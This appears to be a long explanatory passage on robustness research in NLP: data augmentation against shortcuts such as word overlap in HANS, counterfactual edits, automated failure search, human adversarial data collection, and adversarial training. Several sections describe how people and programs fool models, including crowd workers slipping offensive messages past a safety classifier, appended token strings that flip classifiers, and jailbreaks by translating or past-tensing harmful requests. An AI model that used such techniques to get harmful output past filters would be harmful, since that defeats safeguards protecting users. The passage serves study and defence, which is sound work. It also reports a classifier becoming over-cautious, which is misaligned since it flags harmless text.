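McCoy and colleagues, who built HANS to expose reliance on word overlap, also tried to correct it by adding 30,000 new examples to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. They made these examples from the same 30 templates as the test. BERT then scored 100% on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the extra data. The decomposable attention network still correctly classified only 26% of the examples that break the lexical overlap rule, as expected of a network that ignores word order, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

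BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues held out six templates at a time from the training data and tested BERT on those six. The table compares BERT trained on MultiNLI alone with BERT also trained on the extra data, minus the held-out templates.

| Construction left out | Accuracy where the overlap rules are wrong | Accuracy where the overlap rules are right |
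|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager…") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clauses ("…the banker who the tourists saw") | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverbs ("Probably…" and "Certainly…") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clauses after a verb ("said that…" and "remembered that…") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clauses after "unless" and "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
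| Passives ("The senators were helped by…") | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The first three rows are good evidence that the learning carried over to new constructions, because accuracy rose where the rules are wrong and barely changed where they are right. But in the row for "unless" and "because", BERT mostly switched from one default answer to the opposite one. It correctly stopped predicting that "Unless the senators ran…" implies that the senators ran, but it also wrongly stopped predicting that "Because the banker ran…" implies that the banker ran.

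BERT did worst on passive sentences. McCoy and colleagues left out the two passive templates in separate experiments. When they left out the one whose answer is "entailment", the training data still contained many passives with the answer "non-entailment". They suggest that BERT learned to answer "non-entailment" for every passive premise, which would mean that the extra examples taught it a new shortcut.

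They also tried another group's test, which uses comparisons, such as whether a cat is "more nasty" than a dog, that HANS doesn't contain. On pairs that break the overlap rule, training on all 30 templates raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues think accuracy rose less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

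Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples and did not copy the test's templates. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair "neutral". They wanted to know whether BERT did not represent the necessary grammar, or represented it but had not learned to use it for inference. If BERT already represented the grammar, a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

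The results mostly support this second explanation. Adding 1,215 swapped pairs to the training data raised average accuracy on the HANS examples that break the lexical overlap rule from 28% to 73%, while MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Accuracy on prepositional phrases rose from 41% to 89%, although the added pairs had been chosen only for their swapped subjects and objects. Pairs with randomly scrambled words and random labels did not help, so showing BERT that shared words can be unreliable was not enough. These averages cover 15 retrained copies and 100 ordinary ones, so a lucky random seed is unlikely to account for the gains.

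However, accuracy fell somewhat on examples where the overlap rule is right. Accuracy on passives reached only 13%, and training on passive sentences instead gave just 1%. BERT may have lacked the grammar it needed for passives. Gains on the subsequence rule were much smaller, except on one construction, where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%.

BERT labelled every subject-object swap in HANS correctly after training with only 405 swapped pairs. Adding that many counterexamples to MultiNLI would lower the share of cases where the overlap rule is right only from 89% to about 76%, so counterexamples evidently don't have to outnumber the examples that support a shortcut. If the model can already represent the difference between the two groups, using that difference lowers the loss on both.

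### Removing one cue and leaving another

A successful repair can leave a model brittle. In the toy case from earlier, a cue, A, is right in 98% of 100,000 training examples. Suppose that a second cue, B, which the researcher hasn't noticed, is right in 95% of them, independently of A. The researcher adds 96,000 counterexamples in which A indicates the wrong label. A is now right in 98,000 of 196,000 examples, or half, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

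Because the researcher did not know about B, it is still right in 95% of the counterexamples. A model that follows B with 95% confidence has a loss of

$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.199$$

This loss is 71% below 0.693, the loss of a model with no information. A model can therefore achieve most of the reduction in loss during training by switching from A to B, without learning the true rule.

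| Test | Follows A, before retraining | Follows B, after retraining | Follows the true rule, with 3% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| A always wrong | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| B always wrong | 98% | 0% | 97% |

The researcher sees the challenge score rise from 0% to 95% and the ordinary score fall by three points, but without a test for B, they miss the fall from 98% to 0%. Real models usually combine several cues, so the change would be less extreme, but a researcher who tested only for the known cue would still miss it.

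Counterexamples can also introduce a new cue, as they apparently did with HANS's passives and with the last sentence of the SQuAD passages. Testing a repair therefore requires inputs in which such incidental features also vary.

### Editing a text until its label changes

People can weaken many cues at once, including unknown ones, by editing each training text just enough to change its correct label. The original and edited texts together are called counterfactually augmented data. Any cue that the editor leaves alone, such as A or B in the toy case, is then right in exactly half of the examples and no longer helps to predict the label. Contrast sets use the same kind of edit for testing.

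Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI examples so that the correct label changed. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. For SNLI, workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels.

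The edits weakened cues. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a favourable opinion and "horror" an unfavourable one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data the words no longer predicted either opinion. For SNLI, a classifier given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs but 44.0% after training on a mixture of original and edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%.

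Better results on other kinds of text would be more valuable. The table compares BERT models trained on the same number of examples within each task, 3,400 for reviews and 8,300 for SNLI.

| Test | Original examples only | Original and edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Film reviews, edited | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
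| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| SNLI, original | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| SNLI, edited | 55.4% | 67.1% |

The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp support the method, since the workers edited only film reviews. Four other kinds of model also did better on these sources in nearly every case. The comparison used equal numbers of training examples, but the edited reviews took more effort to produce. Workers spent about five minutes on each one, while Kaushik and colleagues already had 19,000 labelled ordinary reviews. They didn't report how a model trained on all 19,000 did on the three other sources, so training on more ordinary reviews might have worked as well.

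For SNLI, the method lowered accuracy on the original test, and Kaushik and colleagues did not test on NLI data from another source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) later reported, in the title of their paper, that edited SNLI data "does not yield better generalization than unaugmented data".

Editing can also introduce new cues. BERT learned to distinguish original from edited film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a model could treat "horror" as a bad sign in original reviews and a good sign in edited ones. It would then score well on both sets but still rely on the old cue on ordinary reviews.

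A model trained on very small edits may also learn too little about the many ways people express an opinion. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, more natural changes to reviews. Training on the changed reviews improved sentiment classification on text from the original source and from other sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

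### Letting a program find the failures

Recent systems automate the search for failures. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with benchmark questions that a chat model gets wrong. Another language model then writes new questions, either on unexplored topics or as variations on a question that has already led to failures. It can search the web or run Python code to work out the right answers, and GPT-5.2 judges the chat model's replies.

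The program arranges the questions in a tree, with each new question branching from an earlier one. To decide which branch to explore, it chooses the question $v$ under a parent $u$ with the highest value of

$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions already generated from a given point, $\hat p(v)$ is the share of those generated from $v$ that the model failed, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures, and the second favours branches that the program has rarely tried. Starting from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this search found questions that Llama 3.1 8B failed 86% of the time. Two earlier automated methods reached 67% and 46%. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the program's reference answers correct, so some of the "failures" are probably right answers marked wrong.

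Huang and colleagues then retrained two models on a mixture of failures and questions the models had answered correctly, which were included to prevent forgetting. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered each question eight times and training made the answers that GPT-5.2 judged correct more likely. Scores on failure-prone questions improved most with 150 to 200 training examples and fell slightly with more. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets contained too many similar failures, which drew the model towards narrow patterns.

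The test failures came from the same kind of search as the training failures. Huang and colleagues grouped failures by type of mistake, but they do not report leaving whole groups out of training, as McCoy and colleagues did with the HANS templates. Because the search is designed to produce variations on earlier questions, some test questions may closely resemble training questions. The results on ordinary benchmark questions show that the model kept its old skills, but not that it became better at avoiding new kinds of failure.

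The program had also chosen test questions that the base models mostly failed, and this selection alone tends to inflate the gain from any retraining. Huang and colleagues do not describe a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary questions, which would show how much of the gain came from targeting failures.

Models that answer questions about images show some evidence of wider gains. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained one model to produce questions and altered images on which a target model disagreed with a group of others. Fine-tuning on these raised PaliGemma 2 3B from 76.0 to 85.3 on AI2D, a standard test about diagrams, and Gemma 3 4B from 67.6 to 73.8 on MMBench, a broader test. Neither test came from the search for failures, so these gains are better evidence of general improvement than higher scores on similar failures would be. However,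 the fine-tuning treated the group's shared answer as correct, and the group mixed models from the same two families, so part of the gain may have come from imitating larger models.

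## Repeated rounds with people searching for failures

A program that searches for failures often produces variations on failures it has already found, whereas people can draw on anything they know. In adversarial data collection, researchers pay people to write inputs that a model gets wrong and other people get right. The researchers either keep the same model throughout (static collection) or update it after each round (dynamic collection), so that the writers have to keep finding new weaknesses.

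### How one round works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds on natural language inference. A crowd worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect". The worker had to write a sentence for which that label was correct but the model would choose a different one. After each attempt, the screen showed the model's probability for each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

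One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left while the crowd chanted its name. The writer had to write a sentence that follows from the passage, and wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model labeled it "neutral". When asked to explain the error, the writer guessed that the word "believed" had made the statement seem uncertain.

The model may also disagree with the writer because the writer is wrong. Two other workers therefore labelled each sentence that seemed to fool the model, and a third settled any disagreement between the two. Writers earned a bonus only if a sentence fooled the model and passed this check.

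Checking apparent failures matters more as the model improves. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of sentences, and checkers confirmed a real error on 18.3% of all sentences. In the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%. The unconfirmed share of apparent failures therefore rose from 38% to about half. Writers' mistakes do not become rarer as the model improves, so they make up a growing share of apparent failures. Models trained on unconfirmed failures from the later rounds scored no better than chance.

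After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on all the data so far, including sentences that the previous model had labelled correctly. They held back at least 1,000 confirmed failures per round as a test set. Some of these came from writers whose work never appeared in the training data, so that a model could not succeed just by learning a writer's habits.

### Do models become harder to fool?

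In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier to detect offensive comments, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each, but the points weren't worth any money. Dinan and colleagues retrained the classifier after every 1,000 successful messages.

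The writers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one, but this rule explains little of the drop, because fewer than 1% of messages in those rounds got past the newest classifier but not the original.

In a fourth round, the writers continued a conversation instead of writing a single message, and their average score rose again, to 2.89. A sentence that is harmless on its own can be an insult in context, such as telling someone who says they love to read that reading the menu doesn't count. The classifier had trained only on single messages, so the earlier rounds did not cover this kind of attack.

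Some of the improvement in the first three rounds probably came from over-caution. Writers could win only by getting something offensive marked as safe, so a classifier that flags more messages of every kind is harder to beat. On the original Wikipedia comments, the share of offensive comments that the classifier caught rose from 82% to 86% over the three rounds, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71%. The F1 score, which combines these two shares, fell from 83.3 to 78.0. A classifier trained on the same number of offensive messages that writers had produced without trying to fool a model scored 82.1.

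Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds on hate speech detection in *Learning from the Worst*. Trained annotators tried to make the model either miss hate speech or flag text that wasn't hateful. For about half of the entries in the last three rounds, they also made a small edit that reversed the correct label. With this method, a model gains less from flagging too much. The later models were harder to trick and did better on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate speech detectors.

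This project became part of Dynabench, an online platform where anyone can try to fool a current model and other people check the results. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) lists four rounds for hate speech, four for natural language inference, three for sentiment and two for question answering, and reports that the last hate speech model reached 94% on HateCheck. The first three inference rounds were those of Adversarial NLI, whose results show in more detail what each round repaired. The table gives BERT's accuracy as Nie and colleagues added each round to its training data. Guessing scores about 33% on the three tests made of inputs that fooled models.

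| BERT's training data | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| The same plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| The same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| The same plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |

The model's score of zero on the first test is by design, because that test contains only sentences the model had got wrong. BERT's accuracy on each round's failures rose most when Nie and colleagues added that round's training data. After training on the first round's data, BERT still did no better than guessing on the failures that writers found in the next two rounds. Its accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed.

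The later failures were new in two other ways. RoBERTa replaced BERT as the writers' target after the first round, and the third round added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts. The change of target also makes it hard to interpret the drop in confirmed errors from 18.3% of sentences in round one to 8.1% in round two, since RoBERTa was already a stronger model. Rounds two and three are easier to compare because both used RoBERTa. On Wikipedia passages, confirmed errors fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 6.4 to 7.4. However, the average time needed to produce a confirmed failure fell slightly, from 355 seconds to 337.

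Training on all three rounds also helped RoBERTa on some tests built by other researchers. Its accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on comparing numbers and from 82% to 86% on antonyms, but changed by less than one point on negation, word overlap and misspellings. The largest gain was on a weakness that writers had often attacked, with numbers appearing in about a third of the first two rounds' test sentences.

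### Questions that beat a reading model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions separately against three increasingly strong models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They did not retrain a model between rounds, although the study is often grouped with these projects. Workers wrote a question about a passage and marked the answer, and the question counted only if the model's answer had little overlap with theirs. Workers beat BiDAF in 59% of attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%. Each collection produced 10,000 training questions.

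Bartolo and colleagues first measured how much a model could appear to improve by chance. They retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data with a different random seed, and it correctly answered 16% of the questions the original RoBERTa had answered wrongly. The same test with BERT gave 19%. Any gain from retraining on failures has to exceed these baselines to show that the model learned something.

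Real gains did exceed it. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa after training on 10,000 questions from each source.

| Source of training questions | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that BiDAF, a much weaker model, had answered incorrectly improved its performance on the kinds of questions it gets wrong almost as much as training it on questions aimed at RoBERTa itself. It also lowered RoBERTa's ordinary score less. Such data can therefore remain useful when a stronger model is released.

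The harm disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the questions to the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions. Adding the questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly raised its score on such questions from 26.7 to 45.9, compared with 73.7 for people. Its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 86.

### A randomised comparison

A model trained on adversarial questions might do better because the writers were more careful or had different passages. To rule this out, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned their 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved.

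The groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the opening 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Everyone received 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage. Writers in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for every question that the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions. It counts as a single round because neither target model changed while people were writing.

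Kaushik and colleagues also wanted to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the researchers put those two in one training set, two chosen at random from the five in another, and two ordinary questions about the passage in a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times and tested them on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 other collections, including news, trivia and biomedical questions.

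On earlier adversarial questions, RoBERTa gave 6 to 9 percentage points more exactly correct answers after training on the questions that fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. On the questions that had fooled RoBERTa in *Beat the AI*, for example, it scored 21.9% instead of 12.8%. But it scored lower on 11 of the 12 other collections, and the exception, DROP, was itself adversarial. BERT also did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six. Training on questions aimed at ELECTRA did not help ELECTRA even on the earlier adversarial sets.

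The detailed scores suggest that successful questions caused much of the harm. The table shows RoBERTa's average exact-match scores, the percentage of answers that match the correct one. The original data are the 23,100 questions that Kaushik and colleagues had used to train the two targets.

| Training questions | Original test | Three adversarial sets | Twelve other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 73.5 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
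| Original plus ordinary | 73.0 | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Original plus random attempts to fool BERT | 72.8 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original plus only successful attempts | 72.6 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary only | 51.0 | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Random attempts only | 50.6 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Successful attempts only | 41.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Training on a random sample of attempts gave the whole gain on adversarial questions and did little damage elsewhere. Including DROP in the average makes the damage look somewhat smaller than it was. Without DROP, average scores were 2.6 points lower after training on random attempts alone than after training on ordinary questions, and 7.3 points lower after training on successful attempts. Still, both RoBERTa and BERT did better on all 12 collections with random attempts than with successful ones.

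The table also shows that keeping the original data in the mix only partly protects the model. It kept RoBERTa's score on the original test within a point of where it started, but adding the successful attempts still lowered the score on the 12 other collections by over four points. A researcher who checked only the original test would have missed this drop.

The damage from successful attempts has two possible causes, which the experiment cannot separate. Writers adapted to BERT's weaknesses, so their successful questions covered a narrower range. In the test portion, 50 of the successful questions began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 of the ordinary ones, probably because BERT was good at finding dates and people. Wrong answers could also have contributed. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and writers' mistakes are probably more common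 among successful attempts, as they were among the apparent failures in Adversarial NLI.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

One round may be too few to judge a method that is supposed to improve through repetition. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages from old books, including science, biography, history and fiction. The task was a simpler form of natural language inference, in which the model decides only whether a sentence follows from the passage.

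Three separate groups of crowd workers each wrote 550 sentences per round. The first group had no model to fool. The second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and a third dataset. The third started with the same model, but Wallace and colleagues retrained it after every round. Writers in the second and third groups saw the model's answer after each sentence and earned a bonus for every confirmed failure. At least three other people labelled each sentence. When they disagreed, Wallace and colleagues kept the sentence only if four out of five agreed. After 20 rounds, each group had about 7,000 usable sentences.

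Writers kept fooling the static model at roughly the same rate, but they fooled the updated model less often over time. The updated model had become harder to fool, but this does not show that it had become better at the task. To test whether it had, Wallace and colleagues and five other researchers wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same ten passages. They tried to cover many kinds of reasoning and did not look at any model's answers while writing.

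On this test, models trained on ordinary data were the most accurate for the first four rounds. Their accuracy then levelled off, while that of models trained on adversarial data kept rising. By round 20, the model trained on dynamic data had reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. The model trained on static data scored between the two, and the differences between all three were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

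The dynamic data also helped a model that the writers had not attacked. Wallace and colleagues trained an ALBERT model on each set, and it reached 83.1% accuracy with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. It made 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with ordinary data, a smaller reduction than RoBERTa's.

Each dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because people took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues consider the extra cost worthwhile because more ordinary data would have added little by the end. Their results suggest that ordinary data is the better choice for a small budget, since it was cheaper and better in the first four rounds.

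The advantage did not extend to other inputs. All three final models did about as well as the model they started from on HANS and on MultiNLI's second test set, which uses kinds of writing absent from MultiNLI's training data. The 26% reduction in errors therefore applies to new sentences about ten familiar passages, and the model had seen roughly 700 training sentences for each passage.

### Why the two studies largely agree

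Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data usually made models worse on other kinds of text, but Wallace and colleagues found that it made them better on a non-adversarial test. The number of rounds explains part of the difference. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, which corresponds to the early part of Wallace and colleagues' longer experiment, when models trained on ordinary data did better even on familiar passages.

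The tests also differed. Kaushik and colleagues used 12 collections that other people had made for other purposes, while the main test in the longer experiment used the training passages. When Wallace and colleagues tried more distant inputs, they found no gain either. The studies differ on whether adversarial data cause harm, but harm should have been less likely in the longer experiment because Wallace and colleagues had people check every sentence and trained on confirmed sentences whether or not these had fooled the model. In that respect, their data resemble the random attempts in the randomised experiment, which also did relatively little harm.

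Neither study shows what 20 rounds on thousands of varied passages would do, which is the question of most practical interest. Wallace and colleagues argue that their small experiment approximates such an effort, because the model could improve quickly with only ten passages to learn. But so few passages may also have prevented the model from learning anything general, and testing this would require a larger experiment.

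### How adversarial data can help or mislead

The bonus for fooling a model discourages the writing habits that left cues in SNLI and MultiNLI, because a model that has learned a cue will answer correctly when a writer uses it. Wallace and colleagues found signs of this in their data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 75.4% on the ordinary set, 69.3% on the static set and 69.7% on the dynamic set. Word overlap was also a weaker clue in the dynamic data. When nearly all of a hypothesis's words came from the passage, the hypothesis followed from the passage 47% of the time, compared with 54% in the ordinary data.

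The static data had about as few of these cues as the dynamic data, so cues cannot explain why the dynamic data worked better, but variety might. The dynamic sentences, which were aimed at the updated model, were less similar to one another and used more distinct word pairs. Their grammar also became more complex from round to round, while that of the other two sets stayed at about the same level. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble learning from a few varied, difficult examples but benefits once it has enough of them, which would explain why ordinary data worked better at first.

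The same incentive can make the data less varied when one trick keeps working. For example, writers who discover that a model is bad with numbers have little reason to write about anything else until the next update. Kiela and colleagues also warn that progress can become cyclical, with a model forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds while the writers concentrate on a new weakness. They recommend keeping the tests from every round, along with good ordinary tests, and training on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data.

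Giving writers something to start from may reduce the narrowing. In Dynabench's sentiment project, some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences were more varied.

### Is the test fair to the model it targets?

A test made of one model's failures exaggerates that model's weaknesses. Suppose that models A and B each get 10% of inputs wrong and that their errors are independent. On a test made only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although the two are equally accurate overall. If B were a retrained copy of A, the difference in scores would look like a large improvement.

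Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that tests written to make a target model fail reward other models for being different from the target, even if they are no better. They add that skills the target has already mastered disappear from the test, because writers cannot make it fail on them. A new model that lacks those skills would not score any lower.

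Some evidence supports the concern. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, trained a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, which targeted RoBERTa, most models scored near chance and the large RoBERTa model scored well below it. Tests that targeted stronger models were also harder for every model, so the failures were not merely quirks of RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues caution that too few such data sets exist for firm conclusions.

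Training on the new data does not remove the bias against the model whose errors were selected. After training on the same mixture, including all three adversarial rounds, RoBERTa beat BERT by five points on MultiNLI but by less than one point on the failures from rounds two and three. Nie and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa has weaknesses that more examples alone cannot fix. That may be true, but testing on examples selected because RoBERTa got them wrong would narrow its lead even if it were not.

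Using several target models makes the selection less one-sided. Nie and colleagues did this to a limited extent, switching at random between copies of RoBERTa trained with different seeds, and the fourth round on Dynabench used two different kinds of model. Bowman and Dahl prefer larger and more carefully checked ordinary tests, with occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems and organisers compare how much effort it takes to find a new failure in each.

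### Applying the method to chatbots

These projects retrained models from 2020 or earlier, which pick a label or copy a phrase from a passage. Their scores are weak evidence of how often people could fool a current chatbot, whose free-form answers are also harder to score. Kiela and colleagues suggest asking the writer whether such an answer is good enough, or turning the task into a multiple-choice question. Asking the writer makes the count of failures depend on that person's judgement, and a multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise a good answer, which is easier than producing one.

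Larger models still need varied training examples. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), which studies attacks generated by programs, argues that small, fixed sets of harmful requests cover too little of the variety of language. Models trained on these sets can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense.

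## Repeated rounds against automated attacks

Crowd workers need minutes to find a single failure, while a program can try thousands of changes to an input in that time. The program can also search again as soon as researchers retrain the model. Training a model on the inputs that such a search finds is called adversarial training. Much of the recent work concerns security, where an attacker might try to get spam past a filter or a harmful answer out of a chatbot.

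### A game between two players

Adversarial training has two players with opposite goals. One changes the inputs to make the model's loss as high as possible, and the other adjusts the model's weights to make that loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $f_\theta$, $x_i$ is one of $n$ training inputs, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $L$ is the loss. $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, and $x_i+\delta$ is the input after change $\delta$. The inner search looks for the change to each input that raises the loss most. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs, and the two steps repeat. For chatbots, the inner search usually looks for changes that produce a harmful answer, and the outer step trains the model to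 refuse.

In practice, a program can only approximate the inner maximum. Some programs edit the text. Others shift the vectors that represent the tokens, which is much faster, but the shifted vectors may not match any real text. Either search may miss the worst change, so a weak search can make a fragile model look robust. The formula also covers only the $n$ training inputs and the changes in $\Delta$. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, researchers have paid much more attention to the inner search than to this limited coverage.

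Repeating the two steps can also lead to the cycles that Kiela and colleagues warned about. Suppose that a model trained against attack A fails on 10% of inputs under A and 60% under B, and that training against B reverses these rates. If each round covers only the latest attack, the attacker can switch every time and succeed on 60% of inputs. If training on both attacks gave the average of these rates, the model would fail on 35% of inputs under either one. Many systems therefore keep old attacks in the training data.

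### Which side gains more from extra computing power

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. Most of their tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful. A program added a short string of tokens to the end of each text, searching for one that changed the model's answer but not the correct answer. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model got wrong after the attack.

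Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, they succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the Pythia models and the Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion weights in rounds of 1,000 examples. In each round they attacked the current model on 200 inputs and added the results to a pool. They took up to 800 of each round's examples from this pool, favouring recent attacks and those with a high loss, and used unaltered text for the rest. They made the search longer from round to round because they had trouble finding successful attacks in later rounds with a search of fixed length.

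On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. With more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to become equally robust. But they needed more compute (arithmetic operations) in total, because they use more for each example.

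Attackers could still do better by spending more. For a success rate $\rho$ and attack compute $\kappa$, Howe and colleagues describe the relationship in models without adversarial training as roughly

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

If $a=1$, ten times as much compute raises an attack's success rate from 0.1% to about 1%, and another tenfold increase raises it to about 9%. Success rates also rose smoothly with compute after adversarial training, though from a lower starting point. A short attack's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a longer attack would also rarely succeed.

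Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. Suppose the attacker needs $A=kD^s$ after the defender has used $D$, where $k$ is a constant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope $s$. If $s$ were 0.5, doubling $D$ would multiply $A$ by $2^{0.5}\approx1.41$, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more than 2% of the time. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute.

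The slope describes how quickly the attacker's and defender's compute grow relative to each other, so a slope below 1 does not mean that attacking takes less compute overall. The defender uses compute once to protect the model on all inputs, while $A$ is the compute needed to attack a single input.

Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually win, because attackers had a smaller advantage against larger models. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from models with at most about 12 billion weights, mostly on simple classification tasks, and from attacks that add a short string to a text. During training, larger models kept any initial advantage in robustness but did not increase it. The trend was also less favorable to defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training. However,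 the researchers used a compute-intensive search to produce training examples, and a more efficient one might improve the defender's position.

### Attacks that the training left out

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that adversarial training makes models less sensitive to changes in their input and so helps them generalize to new kinds of data. Howe and colleagues' results give limited support to this. Training against their strongest attack also protected models of every size against a weaker one that added text in the same place. When the added text came 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones generally kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Training may have partly taught the models to ignore the end of the text, as probably happened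 with BiDAF on the altered SQuAD passages.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found a similar gap in rerankers, models that sort search results by relevance. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a highly relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time. After training against small spelling and word changes, the rate was slightly higher, at 23.0%. Training on inserted text cut it to 0.2% but made the reranker a little easier to fool with small edits. Combining several kinds of training gave the broadest protection and left the models about as good at their ordinary tasks as before.

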